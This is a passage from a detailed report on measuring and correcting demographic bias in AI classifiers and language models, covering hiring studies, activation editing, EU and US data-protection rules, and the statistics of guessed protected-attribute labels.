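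Other studies have found similar problems with newer models and in different settings. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that the direction of the bias can change with the wording of a job advertisement. Inclusive wording favoured non-white candidates, while wording about cultural fit put them at a disadvantage. A fixed instruction could hardly correct a bias that changes direction.

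*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. On a ten-point scale, the models scored women an average of 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. Telling the models to ignore the applicant's name and gender made no significant difference, but replacing the name with a placeholder removed nearly all of the gap.

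That last result was almost guaranteed, because the name was the only difference between the male and female versions. Removing names from real résumés would achieve less, because they contain the other clues described earlier. The placeholder also led GPT-4o to refuse to evaluate 42% of the anonymised résumés, so an employer who removes names should check how the model handles the edited text.

### Editing activations in a large model

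Karvonen and Marks had more success with an edit inside the model. They used artificial prompts about people whose race and gender were known, and averaged the model's activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages, after scaling, gives a direction u of length 1. They then calculated the midpoint b between the groups along that direction and changed each activation v as follows:

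v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Suppose activations along the direction for race average 3 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. The midpoint is 2, so activations at 2.6 and 0.9 both move to 2. The linear erasure described earlier would move both to zero, which in early tests damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. The midpoint keeps activations closer to their usual values. The researchers applied the edit for race and gender at every layer and every token.

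In the realistic hiring tests, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 percentage points in every case and usually to below 1. It also worked when the résumé revealed race through membership of a college's alumni network, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the directions. The table shows accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test:

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% |
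| Gemma 2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% |

These are strong results for a method that needs no retraining and no labels for real applicants, but they concern only the causal gap, between versions of the same résumé. This gap can nearly vanish while most of the statistical gap between real men and women remains, as happened in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Karvonen and Marks did not measure the statistical gap. They also considered only two races and two genders, and most of their prompts lacked detailed job descriptions.

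The edit requires the weights, so an employer can't apply it to GPT-4o or Claude, though their developers could. Each new model also needs its own directions. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) found that models spread information about race and ethnicity over many internal units, and concluded that developers can't rely on one map for all models. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that, in hiring decisions, Gemma models responded to a candidate's expertise while Llama models relied on other attributes.

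### What the laboratories' own fairness checks cover

Developers of closed models publish some results of their fairness tests in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Most of these tests don't cover what an employer or a forum would want to know.

OpenAI's July 2026 system card lists only one bias evaluation, for "first-person fairness". It tests whether ChatGPT treats its users differently, for example because of their names. The original study, described in OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, covered two genders, four races and ethnicities, and 66 tasks. An employer, however, needs to know how the model judges other people, such as job applicants, and whether it recognises qualified men and women equally often.

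Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 lists checks for political even-handedness, election integrity and stereotypes. The company says both models perform much like earlier ones on prompts about bias and integrity.

The stereotype check uses BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about people from different groups. Some questions ask for something the text doesn't say, such as who stole an item, so the correct answer is "unknown". *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) tested six models on questions that combine race with gender or with social class. The models usually answered "unknown" when they should have, which left too few other answers for a useful comparison between groups. When the text did contain the answer, accuracy depended on whether that answer fitted a stereotype. No model was consistently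 fair and reliable across the combinations.

Developers can't test every use of a general-purpose model in advance. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that developers disclose how their decisions affect fairness, and that the organisations that deploy a model test it rigorously in their own setting. A company that screens résumés would include the TPR gap among its own applicants in its tests, which it can't calculate without knowing each applicant's group.

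## Why are protected-attribute labels so scarce?

Few résumés state the applicant's gender, and website operators usually know even less about the people who post comments. An organisation can ask, but many people decline to answer, and its lawyers may prefer not to have the answers on file. American law generally prohibits lenders from asking applicants about their race or sex. European companies are now allowed to use sensitive data to test AI systems for bias, but the AI Act doesn't require most of them to run such tests.

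### What companies know about the people they serve

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people who build machine learning products at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. Many of the interviewees' teams had demographic information only for whole regions or organisations, if at all. Companies that make software for American schools, for example, usually can't collect it for individual pupils because of school policies and a federal privacy law. The researchers asked 69% of the survey respondents about tools for checking fairness without individual records, and 70% of those said such tools would be very or extremely useful.

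A few teams tried to work with the coarser information and soon gave up, mainly for lack of time and money. One interviewee pointed out a deeper problem, which is that a company may know the demographic make-up of a school but still know little about its own users if only the gifted pupils use its product. Similarly, an employer that knows 40% of its applicants are women, but not which ones, can't calculate a true positive rate for either gender.

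For *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020) interviewed 38 practitioners from 26 organisations, most of them technology companies. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Nearly every company that collected its own data had gender and age, but few had race, except in employment, healthcare and parts of finance. An interviewee from a social media company said, "Every time we do one of these assessments, people ask, 'Where's race?'"

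Outside consultants and companies that sell software to other businesses had the least information. A vendor might build a résumé classifier, but the applicants deal only with the vendor's client, which may be unwilling or unable to share their details. Some consultants used public datasets from a similar field to look for likely failures.

Both groups of interviewees were atypical. Andrus and colleagues chose people who worked on fairness or knew the rules about demographic data. Holstein and colleagues found some interviewees by contacting teams whose products had been in the news for unfair behaviour, and acknowledge that these people may have been unusually motivated. Teams with less interest in the subject probably have even fewer records.

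### Why people don't answer and companies don't ask

Voluntary surveys often fail. An interviewee from the American financial industry told Andrus and colleagues that lenders could collect some demographic data this way, but hardly anyone responded. A social media team trying to diversify its search results asked users whether they would share more about themselves. Users generally said no because they worried about what the platform would then stop showing them.

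Even when labels are collected, they can be hard to interpret. One platform recorded gender as male, female, custom or unknown. "Unknown" included both people who had refused to answer and people who saw no reason to fill in the field, and "custom" did not always mean non-binary. A developer who treats either category as a single group may average over people with little in common.

Companies also have reason to avoid collecting data on protected attributes. A company that compares its error rates for men and women may find a gap it doesn't know how to close, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use that finding in court. One product manager described lawyers weighing the benefits of testing for bias against the risk that the results would leak or turn up in litigation. The interviewee from finance thought that collecting the data more reliably could increase a lender's liability.

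Companies also avoid collecting these labels out of concern for their reputation. A manager at one company said that people already distrusted it with their data, so asking whether they were Black or white was "off the table". Some companies collected a limited amount of data only after the public started paying attention to bias in their services.

People's reluctance to share demographic data depends partly on what they think it is for. In healthcare, for example, clinicians often need this data to treat patients, so using it to check for unfairness is less of a problem. One interviewee compared giving such data to donating blood. An employer would find it harder to make that comparison, because applicants can't easily see how disclosing their religion would help them.

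### How research datasets got their labels

Researchers mostly avoid these obstacles by inferring labels from the texts or paying people to add them. This has made large experiments possible, but each of the three standard datasets measures something narrower than a person's protected attribute.

The gender labels in Bias in Bios come from third-person pronouns, so every biography in the dataset originally contained a clear sign of gender, even if a researcher deletes it later. The labels also cover only "he" and "she", so researchers can't use the dataset to measure how well a classifier recognises non-binary people. No similarly common word reveals a person's ethnicity, religion or disability, so developers can't label those attributes the same way.

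For Moji, the labels come from a statistical model that linked the words in tweets to the census make-up of the neighbourhoods where people posted them. The model labels dialect, so a Black author who writes in Standard American English ends up in the comparison group. Suppose a classifier recognises 60% of happy tweets in African American English and 80% of those in Standard American English, a gap of 20 points. If Black authors write 40% of their happy tweets in African American English and white authors write none in it, the rate for Black authors is 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 80% = 72%, which is eight points below the rate for white authors. The dialect gap can also understate the racial gap, because a classifier could treat Black authors worse for reasons unrelated to dialect.

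In Civil Comments, hired readers labelled the groups mentioned in only about a quarter of the comments. A forum needs to know whether its classifier wrongly flags comments about Muslims and whether it wrongly flags comments by Muslims, but it can use these labels to check only the first.

None of these methods can label an attribute that can't be recognised from the text. For example, an applicant may have a gap in their employment history because of a disability they don't mention. If a classifier marks such applicants down for the gap, a developer who relies on labels from the text won't see that it disadvantages disabled people.

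### How many labels a test needs

A handful of labels isn't enough. In the surgeon example, the classifier recognises 64 of 80 men and 12 of 20 women, a TPR gap of 0.20. If these people are a random sample, the standard error of the gap is:

√(0.80 × 0.20/80 + 0.60 × 0.40/20) = √(0.002 + 0.012) ≈ 0.118

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this, or about 0.23, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −0.03 to 0.43. The employer can't rule out that the classifier treats women slightly better than men, or that the true gap is more than twice the measured one.

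Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of women. Adding more men would barely help, because even with an unlimited number the margin would still be 0.21. To get the margin down to 0.05, the employer would need about 615 surgeons of each gender. If only 4% of the women in the applicant pool are surgeons, as in the earlier example, finding 615 female surgeons would take about 15,400 female applicants. The employer also has to know each person's true occupation, because calculating a TPR for each gender requires both occupation and gender labels.

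Intersections of groups are even smaller. If the 20 female surgeons belong to five ethnic groups, each group has four women on average, and one more mistake in a group of four changes its TPR by 25 points. Dividing 100 surgeons among the 50 combinations of gender, ethnicity and religion from earlier leaves an average of two per combination. A developer who wanted 615 surgeons in each combination would need more than 30,000 in total, even if the combinations were equally common.

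Refusals make these problems worse. If a random half of the surgeons decline to give their gender, the margin of error in the original example grows from 0.23 to 0.33. Refusals are also unlikely to be random. Suppose a classifier recognises 120 of 200 female surgeons, and the employer surveys all 200. If 60% of the recognised women reply but only 30% of those it missed, the employer hears from 72 recognised women and 24 missed ones. The women's TPR then appears to be 72/96 = 0.75, when it is actually 0.60. If the men's TPR is 0.80, the gap appears to be 0.05 instead of 0.20. A larger survey with the same reply rates would have the same bias.

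### What the GDPR restricts

Article 9 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data. According to the notes to *Article 4a* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, these cover a person's race or ethnicity, religion or other beliefs, political views, union membership, health, genes, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data used to identify someone. The list doesn't mention disability, but information about it usually counts as health data.

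Sex and age are not on the list. A company still needs a lawful reason to record them, as with any personal data, but it doesn't need one of the special exceptions in Article 9. Consistent with this, Andrus and colleagues found that companies commonly had gender and age but not race. About 80% of their interviewees worked in the United States, so the GDPR seems to have influenced companies well beyond Europe. Few interviewees thought that it banned collecting special categories outright, but their companies generally avoided the risk anyway.

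Explicit consent is one exception to the ban, but it often doesn't apply. Consent must be freely given, according to an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, written shortly before the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. Someone applying for a mortgage may feel pressured to agree, so the bank probably can't rely on their consent. A job applicant is in much the same position.

Many people will refuse to disclose a protected attribute if they are free to. The analysis describes a Dutch dating app whose company wants to check whether the system discriminates against users who aren't white. The company could ask users for their ethnicity, but the sample would probably be too unrepresentative to be useful for this check.

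### The six conditions of Article 4a

The AI Act originally contained an exception for providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that develop AI for sensitive uses such as recruitment, education or credit scoring. The dating app would not have qualified. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this exception with a broader one, Article 4a. The changes entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Fazlioglu's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

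A provider of a high-risk system may now use special categories of data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. It must meet six conditions, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act* reproduces in full. The table applies them to a company that wants to test a résumé classifier for ethnic bias.

| Condition | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|
| Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective | It must first consider whether it can do without real applicants' ethnicity |
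| Technical limits on reuse, with state-of-the-art security and privacy measures such as pseudonymisation | It can't use the labels for marketing, and should replace names with codes |
| Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff with a duty of confidentiality may see the labels |
| No transfer to other parties and no access for them | It can't publish the labels or pass them to another company |
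| Deletion once the company has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | It can't keep the labels indefinitely for future tests |
| Records that explain why the data was strictly necessary | It must write down why other data would not have worked |

An employer that must consider other data first could test its text classifier on fictitious résumés with different names, without needing any real applicant's ethnicity. But this test measures only the causal gap, and the statistical gap between real groups can be much larger. An employer that wants to measure the TPR gap therefore has a good argument that fictitious résumés aren't enough.

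The limits on sharing and storage also restrict which fairness methods a company can use. Attribute-aware thresholds are hard to use under these limits because they require knowing every new applicant's group for as long as the system is in use. A company that deletes its labels after fixing one model has to collect new ones when an update changes the bias. Researchers can't build a public benchmark from labels that a company isn't allowed to share, so Article 4a is unlikely to produce a successor to Bias in Bios.

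The second paragraph of Article 4a extends the permission to providers of all other AI systems and models, and to deployers, the organisations that use a system someone else has built. The dating app could qualify, as could an employer that rents a résumé classifier or a forum that moderates comments. The processing must still be strictly necessary, and all six conditions apply. The bias must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

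However, the second paragraph explicitly creates no duty to test for bias. A different article requires providers of high-risk systems to do so, but it will not apply to recruitment tools until December 2027. An employer that rents a classifier may therefore collect ethnicity data to test it, but the AI Act doesn't require this.

### The dispute over the exception

The EU's legislators justify Article 4a by arguing that finding and correcting bias is a substantial public interest because it protects people from discrimination. They add that harmful bias can also come from deployers and from systems outside the high-risk list. For example, bias in a tool that scores applications for public permits or licences could exclude some groups from public services.

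The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) broadly agreed in *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026). They accepted that using sensitive data creates risks for the people it describes. But they thought that undetected bias could put more people at risk once a system is in use, and that no list of high-risk systems could cover every harmful one.

The authorities objected that the European Commission's draft was too loose. It required the processing to be only "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems, and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. The authorities wanted to keep the existing standard of strict necessity, limit the exception for other systems to sufficiently serious risks, and see concrete examples. The final text restored strict necessity and gave the example of permits. It names the kinds of harm that justify the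 processing but sets no separate threshold for how serious they must be.

Disability groups were more critical. In *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal*, the European Disability Forum (EDF) agrees that developers must find and correct bias, but argues that the new rules make it too easy to use sensitive data without consent. Companies will often decide for themselves whether they need the data and how much of it, and a ban on reuse achieves little if nobody checks. EDF also fears that companies will take valuable data, such as recordings of sign language or unusual speech patterns, from disabled people without paying them or giving them control over it.

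EDF reports similar concerns from European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, which warned that large-scale collection of sensitive data could become normal. More than 80 children's rights, family and mental health organisations and experts asked for children's data to be excluded, but the final Article 4a does not exclude it.

The IAPP analysis adds a technical objection to exceptions of this kind. Even with everyone's ethnicity on file, a company may not be able to make its system fair, so people would bear the privacy risk without the benefit. The uneven results of fairness methods on text partly support this objection. But with that data, a company can reliably measure a gap between groups even if it can't close it, and may then decide not to use the classifier.

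EDF's strongest point is that the permission to use sensitive data is now much broader than the duty to test for bias. A company that wants sensitive data has a new legal argument for collecting it, while one that fears the results of a bias test can still choose not to run it. Article 4a removes a legal obstacle for companies that were already willing to test, but it does little about the fear of liability that Andrus and colleagues described, and it can't make applicants answer questions about their protected attributes.

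### The unfinished changes to the GDPR

A separate Commission proposal would add an exception to Article 9 of the GDPR for developing and operating AI systems, but its aim differs from that of Article 4a. Under the wording reproduced by the Council of European Dentists (CED, 2026), developers would have to take measures to avoid collecting special categories of data. If they still found such data in a training or test set, they would have to remove it unless removal would take disproportionate effort.

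This would help a company that can't find every mention of someone's illness in the millions of web pages it has collected, but not a developer who needs to know which applicants belong to an ethnic minority, because that developer wants to collect the data that others would have to avoid.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, announced its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). It wants to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data and add safeguards for using sensitive data to train AI models (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Negotiations can start only after the European Parliament agrees its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 9 of the GDPR stays as it is until the two institutions agree on a text.

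### American rules on lending

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The main exception is home loans, for which lenders must collect some of this information so that regulators can look for discrimination. Lenders may also ask as part of a voluntary test of their own compliance, as long as applicants can refuse to answer. Interviewees from finance told Andrus and colleagues that they had to collect demographic data for mortgages but were almost barred from collecting it for other credit.

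Lenders were still responsible for avoiding discrimination in both cases, so some inferred race from surnames and addresses, but the engineers who built the models never saw these inferred labels. Compliance staff tested each finished model and sent it back if they found it discriminatory. Keeping the labels from the engineers makes the test harder to rig, but it also prevents them from using the labels for rebalancing or in-processing.

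In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reduced the legal pressure to look for unequal outcomes. Until then, its Regulation B recognised disparate impact, under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disadvantaged one group without a good business reason. Under a new rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims. The law firm Cooley explains in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* that deliberate discrimination remains illegal, as does the intentional use of proxies to help or harm a protected group.

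The change makes it less risky for lenders to collect data for testing, because a record of unequal results is less likely to create liability, at least under this Act. But it also gives them less reason to collect the data. The second effect will probably be stronger, because testing costs money and still carries risk. Cooley warns that lenders may still be liable for disparate impact under state laws and the Fair Housing Act. A lender also has to be careful about how it closes any gap it finds, since a correction that relies on proxies for sex or race could count as intentional use of those attributes.

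The new rule also removes one reason lenders had to ask about protected attributes. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programmes, which are meant to reach people who would otherwise not get a loan. Separately, the CFPB narrowed its data requirements for small-business lending, one of the few areas outside mortgages where lenders have to ask about owners' sex and race.

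### Records in hiring

Employers tend to have better demographic records than lenders. When Andrus and colleagues did their interviews, people who worked on American hiring software could often get applicants' gender and ethnicity in the categories of the EEO-1 form, an official report on a company's workforce. They used the data to check compliance with the "80% rule", a guideline that each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's rate.

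This check needs fewer labels than a TPR gap. The employer only has to know who was selected and each applicant's group, while the TPR gap also requires knowing which of the rejected applicants were surgeons. A classifier can also fail this check with no TPR gap. In the earlier pool of 500 men and 500 women, a perfect classifier would label 16% of the men and 4% of the women as surgeons. The ratio is 0.25, far below 0.8, even though the classifier finds every surgeon.

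Some hiring companies had client datasets with reliable demographic labels. They generally used the labels only to correct a model before deployment, because practical and legal constraints prevented them from using the labels when making decisions. Labels available only before deployment are enough for rebalancing, in-processing and attribute-blind post-processing, but not for attribute-aware thresholds, which need the label at decision time.

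In Britain, many employers send applicants a voluntary equality monitoring form that asks about ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation. A specific provision in British data protection law lets employers use the answers to review equality between groups, but not to make decisions about individuals. Employers usually keep the forms separate from the applications so that recruiters can't see the answers. This protects applicants, but unless the employer links the two, it can't tell which résumé belongs to which group. It would need a secure way to do this before it could use the forms to test a classifier.

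## Can guessed labels replace recorded ones?

An organisation without protected-attribute labels can try to guess them from names, addresses or the texts themselves. In experiments, training a classifier with guessed labels has usually made it somewhat fairer. Using guessed labels to measure the gap between groups is riskier, because the words that reveal a person's group can also influence the classifier's decision. The measured gap may then be much larger or smaller than the real one.

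### Names, addresses and writing

The simplest method is to look up a first name in official records. If 95% of the people with a name are women, the software labels everyone with that name a woman. Surnames can suggest ethnicity in the same way, but many American surnames are common among both Black and white people.

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) therefore combines a person's surname with their address. For surname s, neighbourhood g and ethnic group r, it calculates:

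P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ [P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)]

Here P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in that neighbourhood. The sum covers all groups, and both shares come from census data. Suppose 30% of people with a surname are Black and 70% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 6 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 white Americans. The probability that a resident with that surname is Black is 0.3 × 6/(0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 1) = 72%.

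The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group. It works poorly for people who took the surname of a spouse of another ethnicity, as *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) notes. American regulators used BISG in a case against the car lender Ally that ended in a $98 million settlement. The case was controversial, partly because later tests suggested that BISG exaggerates differences between groups.

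An employer usually has applicants' surnames and addresses, which it can use to guess their ethnicity, but a forum may have only its users' comments. The forum could guess ethnicity from dialect, which is how the Moji labels were made, but it would mislabel Black users who write in Standard American English.

Language models can use any clue in a text, which makes gender easy to guess from biographies full of pronouns, as in Xian and colleagues' experiments. The 2025 study gives figures for a harder kind of text. Its researchers guessed the gender of 736 American politicians from their tweets, using three neural models:

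| Information used | Men guessed correctly | Women guessed correctly | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 87.8% | 56.7% | 72.2% |
| Text and emoji | 85.5% | 67.5% | 76.5% |
| Text and images | 83.2% | 67.9% | 75.6% |

All three models misclassified women more often than men, and the text-only model did little better than chance on women. Politicians are an unusual group, though, and a current language model might do better.

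### When errors shrink the gap

Suppose the guesser makes mistakes at random, so that, among surgeons of the same gender, a wrong guess is equally likely whether or not the classifier recognises the person. Each guessed group is then a mixture of men and women, and its true positive rate is a weighted average:

TPR of guessed women = P(woman | guessed woman) × women's TPR + P(man | guessed woman) × men's TPR

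The same formula holds for guessed men. Subtracting one from the other gives:

measured gap = true gap × [P(woman | guessed woman) − P(woman | guessed man)]

These probabilities are all calculated over surgeons, because the TPR covers only surgeons. In the surgeon example, the classifier recognises 64 of 80 men and 12 of 20 women. If the guesser mislabels 10% of each gender, the group labelled women contains 18 women and 8 men, and the group labelled men contains 72 men and 2 women. The factor is 18/26 − 2/74 = 0.67, so the measured gap is 0.13 instead of 0.20.

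A 10% error rate hides a third of the gap because women are rare among surgeons, so even a few misclassified men make up a large part of the surgeons guessed to be women. With the accuracy of the text-and-emoji model, the gap would appear to be 0.09, or 0.45 times its true size.

An employer that knows the factor can reverse the calculation, since 0.13/0.67 is about 0.20. But the factor has to come from data on surgeons. In the full pool of 500 men and 500 women, the same 10% error rate gives a factor of 0.8, and dividing by that would give an estimate of 0.17.

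### Why text can push the error either way

Mistakes in guessed labels are unlikely to be random when the guesses come from the same text as the decisions. Words associated with women may make the classifier less likely to predict "surgeon" and the guesser more likely to predict "woman". Female surgeons who use few of these words are then more likely to be labelled as men and correctly classified as surgeons, while male surgeons who use many of them are more likely to be labelled as women and missed by the classifier.

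The opposite pattern is also possible. A very short biography may contain too little information to show either gender or occupation. If the guesser defaults to "man" in such cases, the men's group will include women whose occupation the classifier missed. The guesser may also label a man as a woman because he operates at a women's hospital, although the classifier easily identifies him as a surgeon.

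The guesser is wrong about two women and eight men in each of the last three rows of this table, but the measured gaps are very different:

| Surgeons with the wrong label | TPR of guessed men | TPR of guessed women | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A random 10% of each gender | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Two recognised women, eight missed men | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Two missed women, eight recognised men | 0.76 | 0.77 | −0.01 |

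The last two rows are extreme cases, but they show that an employer needs to know more than a guesser's error rate to judge how far to trust the measured gap.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in lending. In its example, a rich neighbourhood has 70 applicants from an advantaged group and 30 from a disadvantaged one, and a poor neighbourhood has the reverse. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. An auditor who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would measure rates of 100% and 0%, a gap of 100 points.

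In another of their examples, the lender slightly favours the disadvantaged group within each neighbourhood but still approves more people in the rich one. The true gap is 10 points, but the auditor measures 46.

### Using probabilities instead of labels

An auditor can avoid choosing a single label. A resident of the rich neighbourhood can count as 70% of a person in the advantaged group and 30% of a person in the other. This weighted method gives the correct gap of 40 points in the first lending example. In the second it gives 18 points, which is closer to the true 10 but still too high. Chen and colleagues proved that its error for each group approaches:

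estimated rate − true rate = −E[Cov(membership of the group, approval | clues)] / P(group)

The clues are the information used to guess a person's group, here their neighbourhood. The covariance is zero if people with the same clues have the same chance of approval regardless of their group.

They tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications for which applicants had reported their race. They guessed race from the neighbourhood alone, because the public data contain no surnames. Assigning single labels exaggerated the differences between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while the weighted method understated them. Requiring more certainty before assigning a label made the exaggeration worse. Requiring 90% certainty also left 63% of applicants without a label.

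The formula suggests that, for text, guessing the protected attribute from the same text the classifier reads works better. If the classifier reads only a résumé, that résumé fully determines its decision, so the covariance is zero and the weighted method gives the correct demographic parity gap. But the guessed probabilities have to be accurate for these particular applicants, and the employer needs some real labels to check that.

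The TPR gap requires a further assumption, because it also depends on who is qualified. Among people with the same text, gender must not help predict the correct answer. This may be roughly true when the correct answer is a stated occupation. It would be false when the correct answer is a past manager's rating, if managers rated women lower than men with identical résumés.

### Gaps that more data can't pin down

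Without such assumptions, even unlimited data may not determine the gap. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, consider an auditor with two separate datasets. One contains decisions and clues such as surnames and addresses, and the other, such as a census, contains clues and race. The auditor knows how many people with a given set of clues are Black and how many the lender approved, but not how far these groups overlap. For each set of clues, the overlap has to satisfy:

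max(0, P(Black) + P(approved) − 1) ≤ P(Black and approved) ≤ min(P(Black), P(approved))

Suppose 40% of the applicants who share certain clues about race are Black, and the lender approves 60% of that group. The share of the group who are both Black and approved can be anywhere from 0 to 40%, so the lender may have approved all of the Black applicants or none of them. If 95% of the group are Black, that share is between 55% and 60%, so the approval rate for Black applicants is between 58% and 63%.

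Kallus and colleagues combined these limits into a range for the overall gap. They proved that such data generally can't determine the demographic parity gap or the TPR gap exactly. The data can do so if the clues perfectly predict either the group or the outcomes, or if group and outcomes are unrelated among people with the same clues.

A test on a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications used county, income or both as clues to race. The resulting ranges all contained the true demographic parity gap, but they were wide and all included zero. In a medical example, genetic information predicted race much better and gave much narrower ranges. A biography full of pronouns probably resembles the genetic case, while an anonymised résumé may be closer to the mortgage one. A wide range is still useful as a warning against relying on a single figure, and a range that excludes zero would show that a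 gap exists.

### Training with guessed labels

Guessed labels are more useful for training because a correction can help even if it is too weak. In the surgeon example, reweighting with perfect labels would raise women's share of the total weight from 20% to 50%. With labels that are wrong for a random 10% of each gender, it would raise their share to 36%, about half the intended increase.

The 2025 study found a similar pattern on the politicians' tweets. The task was to predict each politician's party, and the researchers tested six fairness methods with guessed and with recorded gender labels. They scored fairness by dividing the lower of the two genders' rates of positive predictions by the higher one, so 1 means equal rates. The uncorrected classifier scored 0.52. The table shows the results with guesses from text and images:

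| Method | Guessed labels | Recorded labels |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Reweighting | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Making feature distributions more alike | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Training under a fairness constraint | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Separate thresholds | 0.71 | 0.94 |

Guessed labels produced roughly half the improvement that recorded labels did, with almost no change in accuracy. All six methods reached the 0.8 required by the 80% rule when they used recorded labels, but none did with guessed labels. The measure compares only how often the classifier predicts each party, so the experiment doesn't show the effect on TPR gaps.

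The researchers also simulated label errors in two tabular datasets, about reoffending and credit card debt. Fairness generally improved as the labels became more accurate, and it made little difference whether the errors fell mainly on one group. Separate thresholds worked best when more than 90% of labels were correct, but had no clear advantage at 70–80%. The researchers recommend using guessed labels only if at least 75% are correct. That advice is hard to follow without real labels, because a developer would need them to check the guesses and to see whether the correction worked.

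Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023), in *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, compared 14 classifiers on four tabular datasets, none of them text. Two classifiers had no fairness correction, seven used sex labels and assumed they were correct, three allowed for errors in the labels, and two ignored the labels. The researchers reversed each person's recorded sex with a probability between 10% and 90%, then measured fairness with the true labels.

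Four classifiers did consistently well. Two assumed the labels were correct (one of these used reweighting), one allowed for errors in the labels, and one ignored the labels. The three methods designed for noisy labels did not generally do better than ordinary ones, and two of them had accuracy problems.

This evidence supports guessed labels less than it seems to. At a reversal rate of 50%, the labels contain no information about sex, yet most classifiers still had roughly equal error rates for men and women, so the labels can't have made them fair. On two of the datasets, even the uncorrected classifiers were roughly fair when the labels were accurate. The fairness measure also averages the differences in true and false positive rates, so a gap of 20 points in one can cancel a gap of −20 points in the other. Finally, Ghosh and colleagues reversed labels at random, so they didn't test the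 case that makes text difficult, where wrong guesses are linked to decisions.

### Testing a chatbot with different names

An auditor who chooses the users' names doesn't have to guess anyone's group. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's original first-person fairness study, tested six models this way. The researchers took the first messages of real ChatGPT conversations and generated new answers as if the user had a name typical of a particular gender or ethnic group. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of conversations.

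GPT-4o then compared pairs of answers and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. Some such pairs occur by chance. For example, if ChatGPT suggests education projects half the time and engineering projects the other half, regardless of gender, a woman will get education and a man engineering in 25% of pairs, and the reverse will happen in another 25%. The researchers therefore subtracted the rate of reversed pairs from the rate of stereotyped pairs, which gives zero in this example.

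On random English conversations, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model. The rate was higher for open-ended tasks. It was above 2% when users asked GPT-3.5 Turbo for a story, but below 1% on every task for the other models. The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, and found roughly 3 to 12 times less bias afterwards. They found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or ethnicity.

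The results for gender are more reliable than those for ethnicity. On a sample of answers, people's ratings correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.86 for gender but only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and white names. The test also changes only the name and keeps the message the same, so it can't detect bias that depends on what different groups ask about or how they write.

The version in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 system card uses more than 600 difficult prompts, again with GPT-4o as the judge, and compares only male and female names. GPT-5.5 performed about as well as its recent predecessors. OpenAI chose prompts that had produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, an older model, so the test could miss new biases. Regular testing can still detect when a model gets worse on these prompts.

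### Does guessing defeat the purpose of privacy law?

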